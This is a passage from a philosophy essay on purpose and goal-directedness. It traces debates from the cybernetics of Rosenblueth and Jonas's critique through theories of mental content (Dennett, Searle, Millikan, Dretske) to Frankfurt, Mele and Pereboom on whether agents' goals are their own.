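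His account has an advantage when the goal doesn't exist. A man may spend a week digging for treasure in a field where nobody ever buried any. The 1943 definition treats his goal as a correlation with another object, but there is no treasure for his digging to be correlated with, and no signals come from it. His desire can still be about a treasure that isn't there. This is a serious problem for the definition, and raising it doesn't assume that purpose requires feelings or a self. The man's purpose requires only some state that represents the treasure. The cyberneticists could have tried to build a machine with such a state, though it is a further question whether that state would really be about treasure.

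Taylor's account doesn't require self-determination either. The daughter raised to enter the family firm wants to join it and believes an accountancy course will help, so her behaviour is purposeful by his standard.

### Jonas on endings and goals

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas published a fuller critique of cybernetics in 1953, and reprinted a version of it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought the whole theory depended on a confusion about the words "final condition". An end can be the point where a process stops or the thing that the process is for. Every process that stops has an end in the first sense, but it may not have one in the second. A falling stone comes to rest on the ground and a neglected clock stops, but neither process has that result as its purpose.

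Rosenblueth and colleagues can give a partial answer, because they require feedback as well as a final condition. A torpedo turns to follow its target ship if the ship changes course, but a falling stone doesn't swerve if someone moves the patch of ground beneath it. The feedback requirement therefore excludes many processes that merely end in a particular state.

The definition doesn't obviously exclude them all. A marble released on the side of a bowl of syrup slides to the bottom, covering roughly the same fraction of the remaining distance every second. It obeys the equation for the lamp-facing machine, with *k* between 0 and 1, and returns if someone pushes it aside. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" could have dismissed the marble as passive in 1943, since gravity supplies the energy, but this reply was no longer available once the compass had been admitted. A better response would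 be to require a part that registers the error and is separate from the part that acts on it. A thermostat has such a part, its metal strip, but the marble does not. Checking for one means looking inside the object, however, which the paper's method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jonas's first objection therefore holds against the definition, as does Taylor's about correlation, and anyone who defines goal-directedness purely as recovery from disturbance will have the same problem.

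### Whose goal the torpedo misses

Jonas's second objection would stand even if the cyberneticists repaired their definition. He imagines a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. He then replaces the pilot with a regulator that connects detectors to a rudder. Jonas denies that the regulator acquires the pilot's purpose by doing her job, or that the torpedo as a whole acquires it. In his view, the torpedo is still an instrument for carrying out what some person wants.

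He applies this to the comparison with the cerebellar patient. The patient's hand and the badly damped machine may move in exactly the same way. But when the machine misses its target, *our* goal goes unachieved, whereas the patient fails at something he himself was trying to do. Even an accurate description of the swings leaves this difference out. The comparison may still be good science, since Rosenblueth and his colleagues were proposing a hypothesis about the cerebellum, which doesn't depend on whose goal is missed.

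Nahas defends a general version of the argument. He holds that goals must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe them, so any purpose a machine gets from outside depends on someone already having a purpose. This seems right about a knife but less convincing about a torpedo that homes in on engine noise. Suppose the torpedo turns round and pursues the submarine that fired it. It is plainly steering towards the submarine, and we can't describe its behaviour correctly if we mention only the goals of the crew and the designers. The submarine is its target in the sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues defined, even though nobody wants the torpedo to pursue it. The torpedo still hasn't chosen this target and has no means of rejecting it.

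The example of the patient is also more complicated than Jonas's use of it suggests. In the 1943 paper, the patient tries to lift the glass because someone has asked him to, and thirst plays no part. His goal came from another person, as the torpedo's did, but the failure is still his own when the water spills. This is probably because he understood the request, agreed to it and could have refused. If so, a goal that started with someone else can become a person's own, and knowing who had it first isn't enough to tell us whose goal it is.

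### Need and concern

Jonas, by contrast, thinks that detectors and motors, however well connected, provide only perception and movement. An animal also has concern, in that it acts because it needs things. A machine exists whether it is switched on or off, but an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist. Jonas calls this "needful freedom", because the organism keeps its form while its material changes, and so needs fresh material. This part of his work later influenced theories of living organisation.

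Unlike the objection about endings, this one assumes that nothing has a purpose unless something matters to it, and a cyberneticist could disagree. Rosenblueth and colleagues were defining a kind of behaviour and never claimed that torpedoes care about anything. They did claim that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had so far appeared that would require different methods of study. Jonas has a good reply to this in a point he makes about modern science in general. According to Hverven and Netland's *Projection or encounter?* (2021), he regards the exclusion of purposes from nature as a rule about how to investigate, not a finding. Similarly, people who have decided to study only outward behaviour can't claim to have discovered that inner concern is absent.

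To show that organisms really have purposes of their own, Jonas appeals to our experience of being alive. He adds that anyone who denies that purpose is real contradicts himself, because he is arguing in order to convince people. That argument works against someone who says there are no purposes, but the cyberneticists say that purposes exist and consist in feedback. The appeal to experience supports purposes in human beings and perhaps in dogs, but it gets weaker for organisms less like us. Hverven and Netland, who are sympathetic to Jonas, worry that he relies too much on resemblance to us when he attributes purpose to other creatures.

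A bacterium has something at stake by Jonas's standard, but it apparently has no self-determination. The patient with the glass, on the other hand, may not need the water, but he can still decide whether to take part in the test.

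## Where mental content comes from, 1971 to the 1990s: Dennett, Searle, Millikan and Dretske

The man digging for treasure wants something that isn't there. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a mental state, such as his desire, is about. From the 1970s they tried to explain what gives a state its content, and so what makes a thirsty animal's desire a desire for water. Their theories also bear on whether a system's goals are its own, since a state might get its content from an observer, a designer, the animal's own brain or its evolutionary past.

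### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but take far too much calculation, so people mostly use it when something breaks down. From the design stance, she would read the program and assume that every part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance, in which she assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out the most rational move. If she attacks its queen, she can expect it to protect the queen, even if she knows nothing about its program.

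Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone can explain and predict in this way, at least sometimes. A mouse qualifies, since we expect it to avoid the hole where a cat is waiting and go to the one with the cheese. Creatures on another planet would also qualify if natural selection had shaped them, because we could estimate their goals from what they need to survive and reproduce. The definition applies whatever the system is made of, wherever it came from and whether or not it is conscious. Dennett doesn't claim in 1971 that the chess computer *really* has beliefs and desires. He thinks doubts about whether it does are misplaced, because someone who prefers to talk about its stored information and goal specifications will predict the same moves.

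One worry is that the computer's goals then depend on how good we are at physics. A being that could calculate every move from the voltages would not need the intentional stance, so the computer would have goals relative to us but not relative to that being. Dennett's point about natural selection in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) suggests a reply. He writes that we could describe selection without mentioning reasons, but we would miss a real pattern that supports predictions about other circumstances. Similarly, a being that knew only the voltages in one computer would not know that many differently built computers would also have protected the queen.

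The programmers gave the chess computer the goal of winning, but its opponent would predict the same moves whoever had supplied that goal. Treating the computer as the goal's author wouldn't help us predict or explain its behavior, because it never does anything that suggests it has reconsidered whether to play chess. By the standard of the intentional stance, the computer has a goal but no self-determination, though Christian List later extended the same kind of reasoning to free will.

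### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The American philosopher John Searle thought that successful prediction had nothing to do with real intentionality. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three statements. A person who hasn't drunk anything all day says that he is thirsty. He also says that his lawn, unwatered for a week, is thirsty, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The first statement describes original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic. The French sentence has real intentionality too, but derives it from French speakers, who could have used the same string of letters for something else or for nothing. The lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty. Searle stresses that this "as-if intentionality" isn't a kind of intentionality, and he says the same of the thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature.

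Searle argues that if we ignored the difference between as-if and real intentionality, everything would have a mind. A falling stone, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. This objection is less damaging to Dennett than it looks, because the intentional stance is justified only when it improves our predictions. We can already predict the stone's motion from a simple law, and adding that it wants to fall doesn't improve the prediction.

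Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) had given a more famous argument about computers. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he can't read and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that they can't tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Suppose one of his answers means "I would like a glass of water". The people outside can read it as a request, but nobody in the room is asking for water. Searle concludes that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that any intentionality it appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. In his view, connecting the room to a camera and a robot's limbs would not help, because he would still be matching shapes without knowing how they related to the camera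 or the limbs.

Critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man inside it didn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, so that he contained the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. Even if Searle is right, he has only shown that following a program isn't enough for content. Someone who thinks that content comes from a history of selection or learning can agree. Searle also accepts that an artefact could think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain, so he doesn't rule out the computer because it is man-made. His later work adds the condition that only a being that could have conscious intentional states could have any intentional states at all, a "very strong claim" that Uriah Kriegel quotes.

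Thirst is a good example of original intentionality. On Searle's account, an animal's thirst is a biological fact that doesn't depend on any user or observer. But thirst is a poor example of self-determination, because nobody decides to be thirsty.

### What counts as a mistake

Correlation alone may not explain how a state can be false, but errors in artefacts are easy to explain. Dennett describes the coin detector in an American drinks machine, which goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter and sometimes when they insert a worthless metal slug. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because the people who build and use the detector want it to accept quarters. Suppose someone ships the detector to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard machines can't tell a US quarter from a quarter-balboa minted between 1966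 and 1984. Once a Panamanian owner has installed the detector to collect balboas, accepting a balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

A frog has no owner to set a standard. It will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and we might say either that its eye wrongly signalled a fly or that it correctly signalled a small, dark, moving thing. If we keep adding alternatives, so that the signal means "fly or pellet or moving spot", the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

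Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) offers a solution of a type now called teleosemantics. She starts with what she calls an organ's proper function, which is, roughly, whatever earlier organs of its kind did that explains why such organs still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their proper function. Something can have a proper function that it usually fails to perform. For example, the function of sperm is to reach an egg, even though most never do.

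Millikan then considers which parts of the organism use a signal. In the frog, the parts that snap and swallow use the signal from the eye, and this helped earlier frogs when there was food in front of them. So the signal means roughly that there is food there. When a pellet triggers the signal, the signal is false, even in a laboratory where the frog has only ever met pellets. The same approach suggests that if the ancestors of *Bacillus subtilis* benefited from following ethanol because it led to food, then a state that ethanol causes could be about food.

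Desires get their content in a similar way. Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, gives the example of hunger, which has food as its content because its role is to get the body to feed itself. Nobody assigned this goal to the animal, so teleosemantics gives a fairly clear standard by which the goal is the animal's own. But the animal has no control over what it wants, because its ancestors' history determined that.

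Selection may not provide very precise content. Many animals, from fish to humans, are highly sensitive to shapes that are symmetrical about a vertical line. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because hardly anything in nature looks like that except another animal facing you. On this view the signal means something like "someone is looking at you", and a quick warning is worth the occasional false alarm. It is less clear whether the signal means a predator in particular, or a predator, rival or mate. Dennett thinks that no further fact would settle this, because selection left no record of what the detector is for. He says the same about our own thoughts, which is much harder to accept, since most people are confident that they know what they mean.

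Searle objects that selection can't explain his belief that Flaubert was a better novelist than Balzac, since no ancestor survived by having it. Millikan answers that selection can favour a general mechanism that produces new states. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so a pattern can have that function even if no chameleon has displayed it before. This explains how a new belief could have a function, but it falls far short of explaining literary judgement.

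### Reasons that an animal has learned

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food, but the cuckoo surely doesn't know this. Dennett calls such a reason free-floating. Fred Dretske thought that an individual's own beliefs and desires explain its behaviour only when it has learned that behaviour, so they don't explain what the newly hatched cuckoo does.

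He developed the idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a young jay eats a butterfly with a certain orange pattern, gets sick, and avoids such butterflies from then on. A state in the jay's brain indicates the pattern, and learning connected that state to turning away because the state indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the jay sick. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain the jay's behavior, and Dretske counts this as the jay's own reason. The jay can also mistakenly avoid a harmless butterfly with the same pattern. The cuckoo's case is different because its genes supplied the connection. Some state in the chick may indicate an egg, but that state leads to pushing because of what happened to earlier cuckoos, not because of anything this chick experienced.

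In letters that Dennett quotes, Dretske accepts that this rules out innate beliefs. He also allows that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it couldn't have it when it was made. A robot that had learned from its surroundings could then have reasons that an identical, newly built robot would lack.

Jerry Fodor asked when the learning is supposed to stop. If the jay's meeting with the harmless butterfly is still part of its training, the state may just mean "orange pattern", and the jay hasn't made a mistake. Dennett agrees, and adds that natural selection also works by trial and error. If trials during one life can give a state its content, he sees no reason why trials over thousands of generations can't. This seems right as an objection to Dretske's theory of content. But the jay still differs from the cuckoo, because only the jay's behaviour depends on something the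 individual found out. Dretske's distinction may therefore do better as an account of whose reason is behind the behaviour, which is closer to the question Nicholas Shea later took up in his account of an agent's own purposes.

An animal can act for a reason it has learned and still serve someone else's plan. During the Second World War the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at the image of a target, so that their pecks could steer a bomb. The pigeons knew nothing about bombs. They had learned that pecking brought them grain, and by Dretske's standard that was their own reason for pecking, but Skinner had decided what they would learn.

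### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on your distant descendants to take an interest. You could put it in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but someone might build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot with the capsule inside, which can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy. These two strategies are much like those of plants and animals.

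Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel, or judge when to form an alliance. Its ultimate goal is to preserve you, and from that it will work out subsidiary goals, some of which may lead to century-long projects. It will also need to monitor its own states, and it will be able to report them and have opinions about what they mean. You can't be sure this will turn out well for you, since another robot might persuade yours to give up its mission for a different one.

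People who think that artefacts have only derived intentionality hold that the robot doesn't really decide or plan anything. Dennett replies that we are in the same position. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't act quickly or intelligently to protect themselves, and selection has favoured genes that build bodies and brains to do it. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to preserve its owner, then ours are derived because we exist to preserve our genes. So anyone who is sure that human desires are real must accept that derived desires can be real. Dennett adds that we can learn to ignore the interests of our genes and work out a highest good of our own. People who use contraception already put their own plans before their genes' replication.

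Dennett accepts that genes don't literally have interests. They "could not be more stupid", he writes, and selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But selection does favour hearts for one effect and not for another, and he thinks that if anything deserves to be called original intentionality, it is this process. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed or ignored the suggestion as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But his critics could accept all of the biology and still deny that selection has any goals to pass on.

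### Whether selection has goals to lend

The robot's owner can lend it a goal because she has one. Searle thinks that Darwin's great achievement was to remove purpose from evolution, in which case natural selection has no goal to lend. We now know that a hormone called auxin makes a plant turn its leaves to the sun, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival is just an effect of the turning, though people used to say that the plant turned its leaves in order to survive. Searle even claims that the function of the heart depends on us. In his view, saying that the heart is *for* pumping blood means that it pumps blood and that we value the result.

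This last step goes too far. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they thump, and that would be true even if nobody valued survival. But this is a fact about the past, and it doesn't mean that anything wants blood to be pumped, so Searle is right about the main point. French speakers can give a sentence its meaning because they already have thoughts and intentions, which selection doesn't. If our goals derive from selection, they do so only in the weaker sense that it explains how we came to have them.

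Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, questions whether selection explains even that much. He draws on Elliott Sober's argument that selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gave a mother a useful trait and her daughter inherited it. The mutation and the inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and the death of an uncle who lacked it seems irrelevant. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain such traits when its effects accumulate over many generations, and philosophers of biology still disagree.

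Nanay's other objection concerns functions. A programmer's design settles what a program is for. Selection could settle what my heart is for only if my heart belonged to the same type as my ancestors' hearts, and it is hard to say what would make that so. A similar shape isn't necessary, since a malformed heart is still a heart, and descent isn't enough, since an eagle's wing is descended from an amphibian's foreleg but isn't a foreleg. Having the same function would be enough, but then the explanation is circular. Nanay concludes that the intentionality of computers is derived in a sense in which ours isn't, though he emphasises that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

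If this objection succeeds, it counts against Millikan as well as Dennett, since she also needs to group organs into types. It is less clear that the objection applies to the hibernation robot. The designer's decisions may settle what a simple program is for, but this robot will spend centuries learning and planning in circumstances nobody foresaw, so its designer can't have settled the function of every state it will develop.

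Even if the robot has borrowed its goals from someone and we haven't, it is doubtful that this matters much. Suppose a second robot is identical to the first, except that it descends from a long line of self-copying machines that nobody designed. If having a designer makes the difference, the second robot has goals of its own and the first doesn't, although they make the same plans and respond to the same considerations. And if we discovered that God had designed human beings, we would have to conclude that our desires weren't really ours. Kant was willing to say something like this about the freedom of an automaton that God had built, but it is hard to believe that such a discovery would show that a hungry person doesn't want food. So Dennett makes it implausible that having a designer rules out having real goals, though he doesn't prove that our intentionality is derived in the way a book's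 is.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson's paper *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) contains a thought experiment that tests any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, arguing that it can't recognise people it has never met or mean anything by words it never learned.

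Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so Millikan and Dretske must also conclude that he has no beliefs or desires. Millikan had already accepted in 1984 that this would be true of an accidental double of a person. The theories also differ on the hibernation robot.

| Source of content | Does the hibernation robot want anything on its first day? | Does Swampman? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prediction (Dennett) | Yes | Yes |
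| The causal powers of the brain (Searle) | Not unless its hardware duplicates those powers | Yes |
| A history of selection (Millikan) | Yes, because its designers chose its states for certain jobs | No |
| Individual learning (Dretske) | No, but it could come to | No, but he could come to |

The historical answer seems reasonable in some less fanciful cases. Dennett thinks that if the coin detector reached Panama by accident, its acceptance of the first balboa would mean nothing, because nobody had yet chosen the detector to collect balboas. Sober supposes that a mutation produced the first *Stegosaurus* with cooling fins. He is inclined to say that the fins weren't an adaptation in that animal, although they were in its descendants.

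But it is easier to accept that a new fin isn't yet *for* cooling than that Swampman, who has a dry throat and is walking towards the tap, doesn't want water. Millikan's defenders can reply that she was explaining what desires are in the actual world, where nothing so complicated comes about by chance. This is a fair account of her aims, but Swampman still seems to want the water. History may be a better guide to what a creature's organs and signals are for than to what the creature wants.

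Suppose that on his first night Swampman asks himself whether he wants to go on being a philosopher, and in the morning he resigns from Davidson's job. If he has no thoughts, he hasn't decided anything. If he does have thoughts, as Dennett's and Searle's theories imply, then he has apparently given up a goal that came from a stroke of lightning rather than from a designer, selection or learning.

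### Representing a goal and questioning it

By most of these theories, a frog has states with content even though it has no say in its goals. But self-determination does seem to need a special kind of content. A frog needs a state about food to get food. It would also need a state about its own goal to ask whether food is worth pursuing, and nothing suggests that it has one. Dennett puts the cuckoo chick at one end of a range and a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why at the other. He says humans are late products of evolution that represent their own reasons, which gives them the foresight that natural selection lacks. A person with foresight can see where a goal is leading her and drop it before she gets there.

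The hibernation robot may be able to do this too, since it can report its own states and has opinions about them. Suppose another robot argues that the sleeping owner isn't worth another 200 years of work, and the first robot listens, thinks it over and walks away from the capsule. We could know the content of every state involved and still not know whether it had changed its mind or fallen under the other robot's control.

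## Whose goals are they, 1971 to the present: endorsement, history and manipulation

Suppose a spider walks across a floor, and a boy then ties strings to its legs and pulls the strings so that the legs move in the same pattern. The spider is doing something in the first case, but in the second something is happening to it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this pair of cases in *The Problem of Action* (1978) to argue that the difference depends on whether the spider is guiding its own legs, not on any ability that only people have.

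Frankfurt thought that guidance takes more than feedback. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye guides them, not the person. Guidance doesn't always require corrections, either. Someone coasting downhill in a car may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding it because he is ready to step in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider as one level of action, above involuntary behaviour but below acting on a desire that one identifies with.

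### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt explained what it is to identify with a desire in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but not want it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition in favor of it.

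Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and the desire to abstain is the one he wants to act on. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is literally his too. The wanton addict may have the same conflict, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

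Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and says wantons are not persons. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes call this a bit stipulative, since we would probably still call an adult with no second-order volitions a person. Whether or not the wanton addict is a person, he has goals and doesn't govern them. He can reason as well as anyone about how to get the drug. Anyone who holds that only self-determining systems have real goals would have to say that he doesn't really want the drug.

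### Watson's objection

Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a second-order desire should have any special authority. The unwilling addict's wish that abstinence would win is one more desire, and he could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. A third-order desire would have the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this and said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question open. Watson thought that this was arbitrary if it only meant refusing to form higher-order desires, and that if commitment is what matters, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action, without any desires about desires.

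Watson's own account distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in it. For Watson, people act freely when their judgements about what is worth doing determine what they do. This is closer to how people usually deliberate. A student choosing a career normally starts by asking whether medicine is worth doing, not which of her desires she would like to be moved by. She can reject one of her values on the basis of others, but if she rejected them all at once she would have no point of view from which to judge anything.

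Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the answer forever. It is arbitrary to stop out of boredom, but not to stop because she is confident that more checking would give the same result. A person can likewise stop questioning a desire when she has no reason to expect to change her mind.

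The comparison helps, but it also brings Frankfurt's view closer to Watson's. Being confident about a sum means being confident that the answer is right, and it is hard to see what the addict could be right about except something like whether abstaining is worthwhile. Watson's account has its own difficulty, which he later acknowledged. People sometimes throw themselves into things they don't judge best, such as one more game of cards at two in the morning, without feeling that an alien force is making them play.

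### Where the goals came from

Both accounts depend on how a person's desires and values fit together now, and someone else could arrange that. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the members of a community can do whatever they want, because their upbringing has conditioned them to want only what they can have. They are content with their desires. Robert Kane, quoted in McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014), says their wills still aren't their own, because other people created their purposes.

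In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele described a more sudden change. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth values like Ann's and remove her competing values. Beth finds she now cares about philosophy more than anything. She thinks this over, approves of it, and starts working twelve hours a day.

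Beth now meets Frankfurt's standard for identifying with her desires, and her work follows from her values, as Watson requires. But Ann's devotion to philosophy seems to be her own and Beth's doesn't, at least at first. Mele concludes that whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. It isn't her own if someone instilled it by bypassing her capacity to control her mental life, provided that she can't now shed it and didn't arrange the process herself. Frankfurt disagreed, holding that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what she does, it doesn't matter how she got that way.

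John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combined history with a test of how people respond to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they hold that someone is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is both her own and moderately responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation. To be moderately responsive, the mechanism must let her recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense. For example, if she sees a £1,000 fare as a good reason not to travel, she should see a £2,000 fare that way too. The mechanism must also be able to lead her to act differently for at least one good reason.

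A person makes the mechanism behind her actions her own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually as a child. She comes to see that her choices have effects in the world, and that other people can fairly praise or blame her for them. She must base this view of herself on the evidence, so brainwashers couldn't simply implant it. This lets Fischer and Ravizza distinguish moral education from manipulation, even though parents do a great deal to shape their children's values. Oddly, though, it also means that a philosopher might stop being responsible for what he did merely because he accepted an argument that nobody can fairly blame anyone.

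The two historical accounts also differ about Swampman, the accidental replica of Davidson. If Swampman has any values, nobody instilled them by bypassing his control, so he seems to pass Mele's test from the first moment. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he would first have to take responsibility. Mele's test looks better here, because if Swampman can already examine and change his plans, it is hard to see what having had a childhood would add.

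Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, draws on Fischer and Ravizza to argue that autonomous machines lack the autonomy that persons have, however well they operate. Persons answer to one another. If you challenge what I did, I can justify it or feel remorse, and I recognise you as entitled to ask. Battaglia thinks machines can't take part in this practice. That would be a good reason not to hold a machine responsible, but it is a less direct reason to deny that it could set its own goals, since a planner that thought it owed nobody an explanation might still choose and revise its ends.

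### Professor Plum

If secretly replacing Beth's values makes her less free, we might ask whether ordinary causes do the same to everyone. Derk Pereboom has defended an argument of this kind since 1995. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. His decision fits his character and doesn't come from an irresistible urge. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

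In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been, and guarantees that he decides to kill White. In Case 2, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads to the same decision. In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community had this effect when he was too young to resist it. In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and earlier events lead him to make the decision. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lays out the argument in steps that come to this:

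1. Plum is not free and morally responsible in Case 1.
2. Nothing that changes from one case to the next can explain why he would lack freedom and responsibility in the earlier case but have them in the later one.
3. So he is not free and morally responsible in Case 4.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. He doesn't think the manipulators' intentions are essential, because Plum still wouldn't be responsible if a machine that had come together by accident did the same things to him.

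Pereboom uses "responsibility" to mean deserving blame simply for having acted as one did, and not because blame would do some good. This is narrower than self-determination. Scanlon distinguishes the control a person needs to be responsible for an attitude from what makes the attitude fully their own. So Pereboom could be right that Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 4 without having shown that Plum's goals aren't his own. Plum wants White dead in all four cases, and Pereboom's argument requires this because it concerns someone who acts on purpose.

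### Diana and Ernie

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele removed the intervention during Plum's life and kept only the design. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She lives in a deterministic universe, and knows its laws and its exact present state. She works out that if she assembles a particular zygote in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up mentally healthy and good at controlling himself. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and does it. Mele sets out what he calls the zygote argument as follows:

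1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. The way that normal human zygotes come to exist in a deterministic universe doesn't differ from this in any way that matters to the freedom and responsibility of the people they become.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise, so he doesn't accept the conclusion. Other philosophers have used similar arguments to deny that programmed robots could be responsible for anything.

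Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* (Mickelson 2020) points out that the premises show only that people lack freedom wherever determinism is true, whereas the conclusion is that they lack it because determinism is true. Suppose that nobody could be free in any universe, because nobody can create their own character. Both premises would then be true, but determinism would not be the reason people lack freedom.

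### Finding a difference

A compatibilist can reply to Pereboom by identifying something that manipulation does to Plum but ordinary causes don't. Two recent papers do this for Case 1.

Buckareff argues that Plum isn't even acting intentionally (on purpose) in Case 1. Many philosophers think a person acts intentionally only if their desires or intentions cause their movements in the right way. In Donald Davidson's example of the wrong way, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and then decides to produce the matching movements in his body. The person moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist controls whether the movements happen. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists have the same kind of control over Plum. No second agent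 has this control when natural causes determine a decision.

If he is right, Plum isn't pursuing a goal at all in Case 1, so the case isn't an example of someone pursuing a goal he doesn't govern. But the comparison with Peacocke's example is doubtful. Peacocke's neurophysiologist comes between an intention and a movement, while Pereboom's neuroscientists act before Plum has started deliberating. Plum then weighs his reasons, decides, and carries out the decision himself. Pereboom compares him to a sports fan whose worst traits come out after his team loses a big game. The fan still acts intentionally if he does something awful that evening.

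*Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn 2026) gives a more cautious version of this reply. In philosophy, something "masks" a disposition if it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. A glass packed in styrofoam, for example, won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. Other things can produce a disposition's usual result in a different way. If a gust of wind knocks a skilled golfer's putt off course and a jet from a sprinkler happens to knock it back so that it goes in, the golfer's skill deserves less credit than usual.

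Turyn claims that the neuroscientists are like both the wind and the sprinkler. They interfere with Plum's ability to decide based on reasons, and they also bring about the kind of decision this ability could have produced. So the decision is less his own doing than an ordinary decision would be. Everyday excuses often work this way. We don't blame a paramedic for failing to save someone if he was in handcuffs, unless he put them on himself to avoid having to help. Turyn argues that determinism isn't a mask, because if it were, we would have to say that something had masked a glass's fragility every time the glass happened to survive a fall.

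This explains why pressing the button matters, and it allows that Plum still has his abilities. But nothing masks those abilities in Case 2, so Turyn has to count him as responsible there, and does. Beth is a harder case for the theory, because by the morning after the brainwashing nothing is interfering with her abilities. The brainwashers have changed what she values, and she reasons from her new values as well as anyone could. Her complaint is that she had no say in the change. Turyn says that giving Plum a new set of dispositions would run into many of the same difficulties as controlling him from moment to moment, which several critics think would undermine his agency altogether. It isn't plausible that Beth's new values undermine her agency in this way, since she could go on to write good philosophy for the next thirty years.

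### Accepting the designed agent

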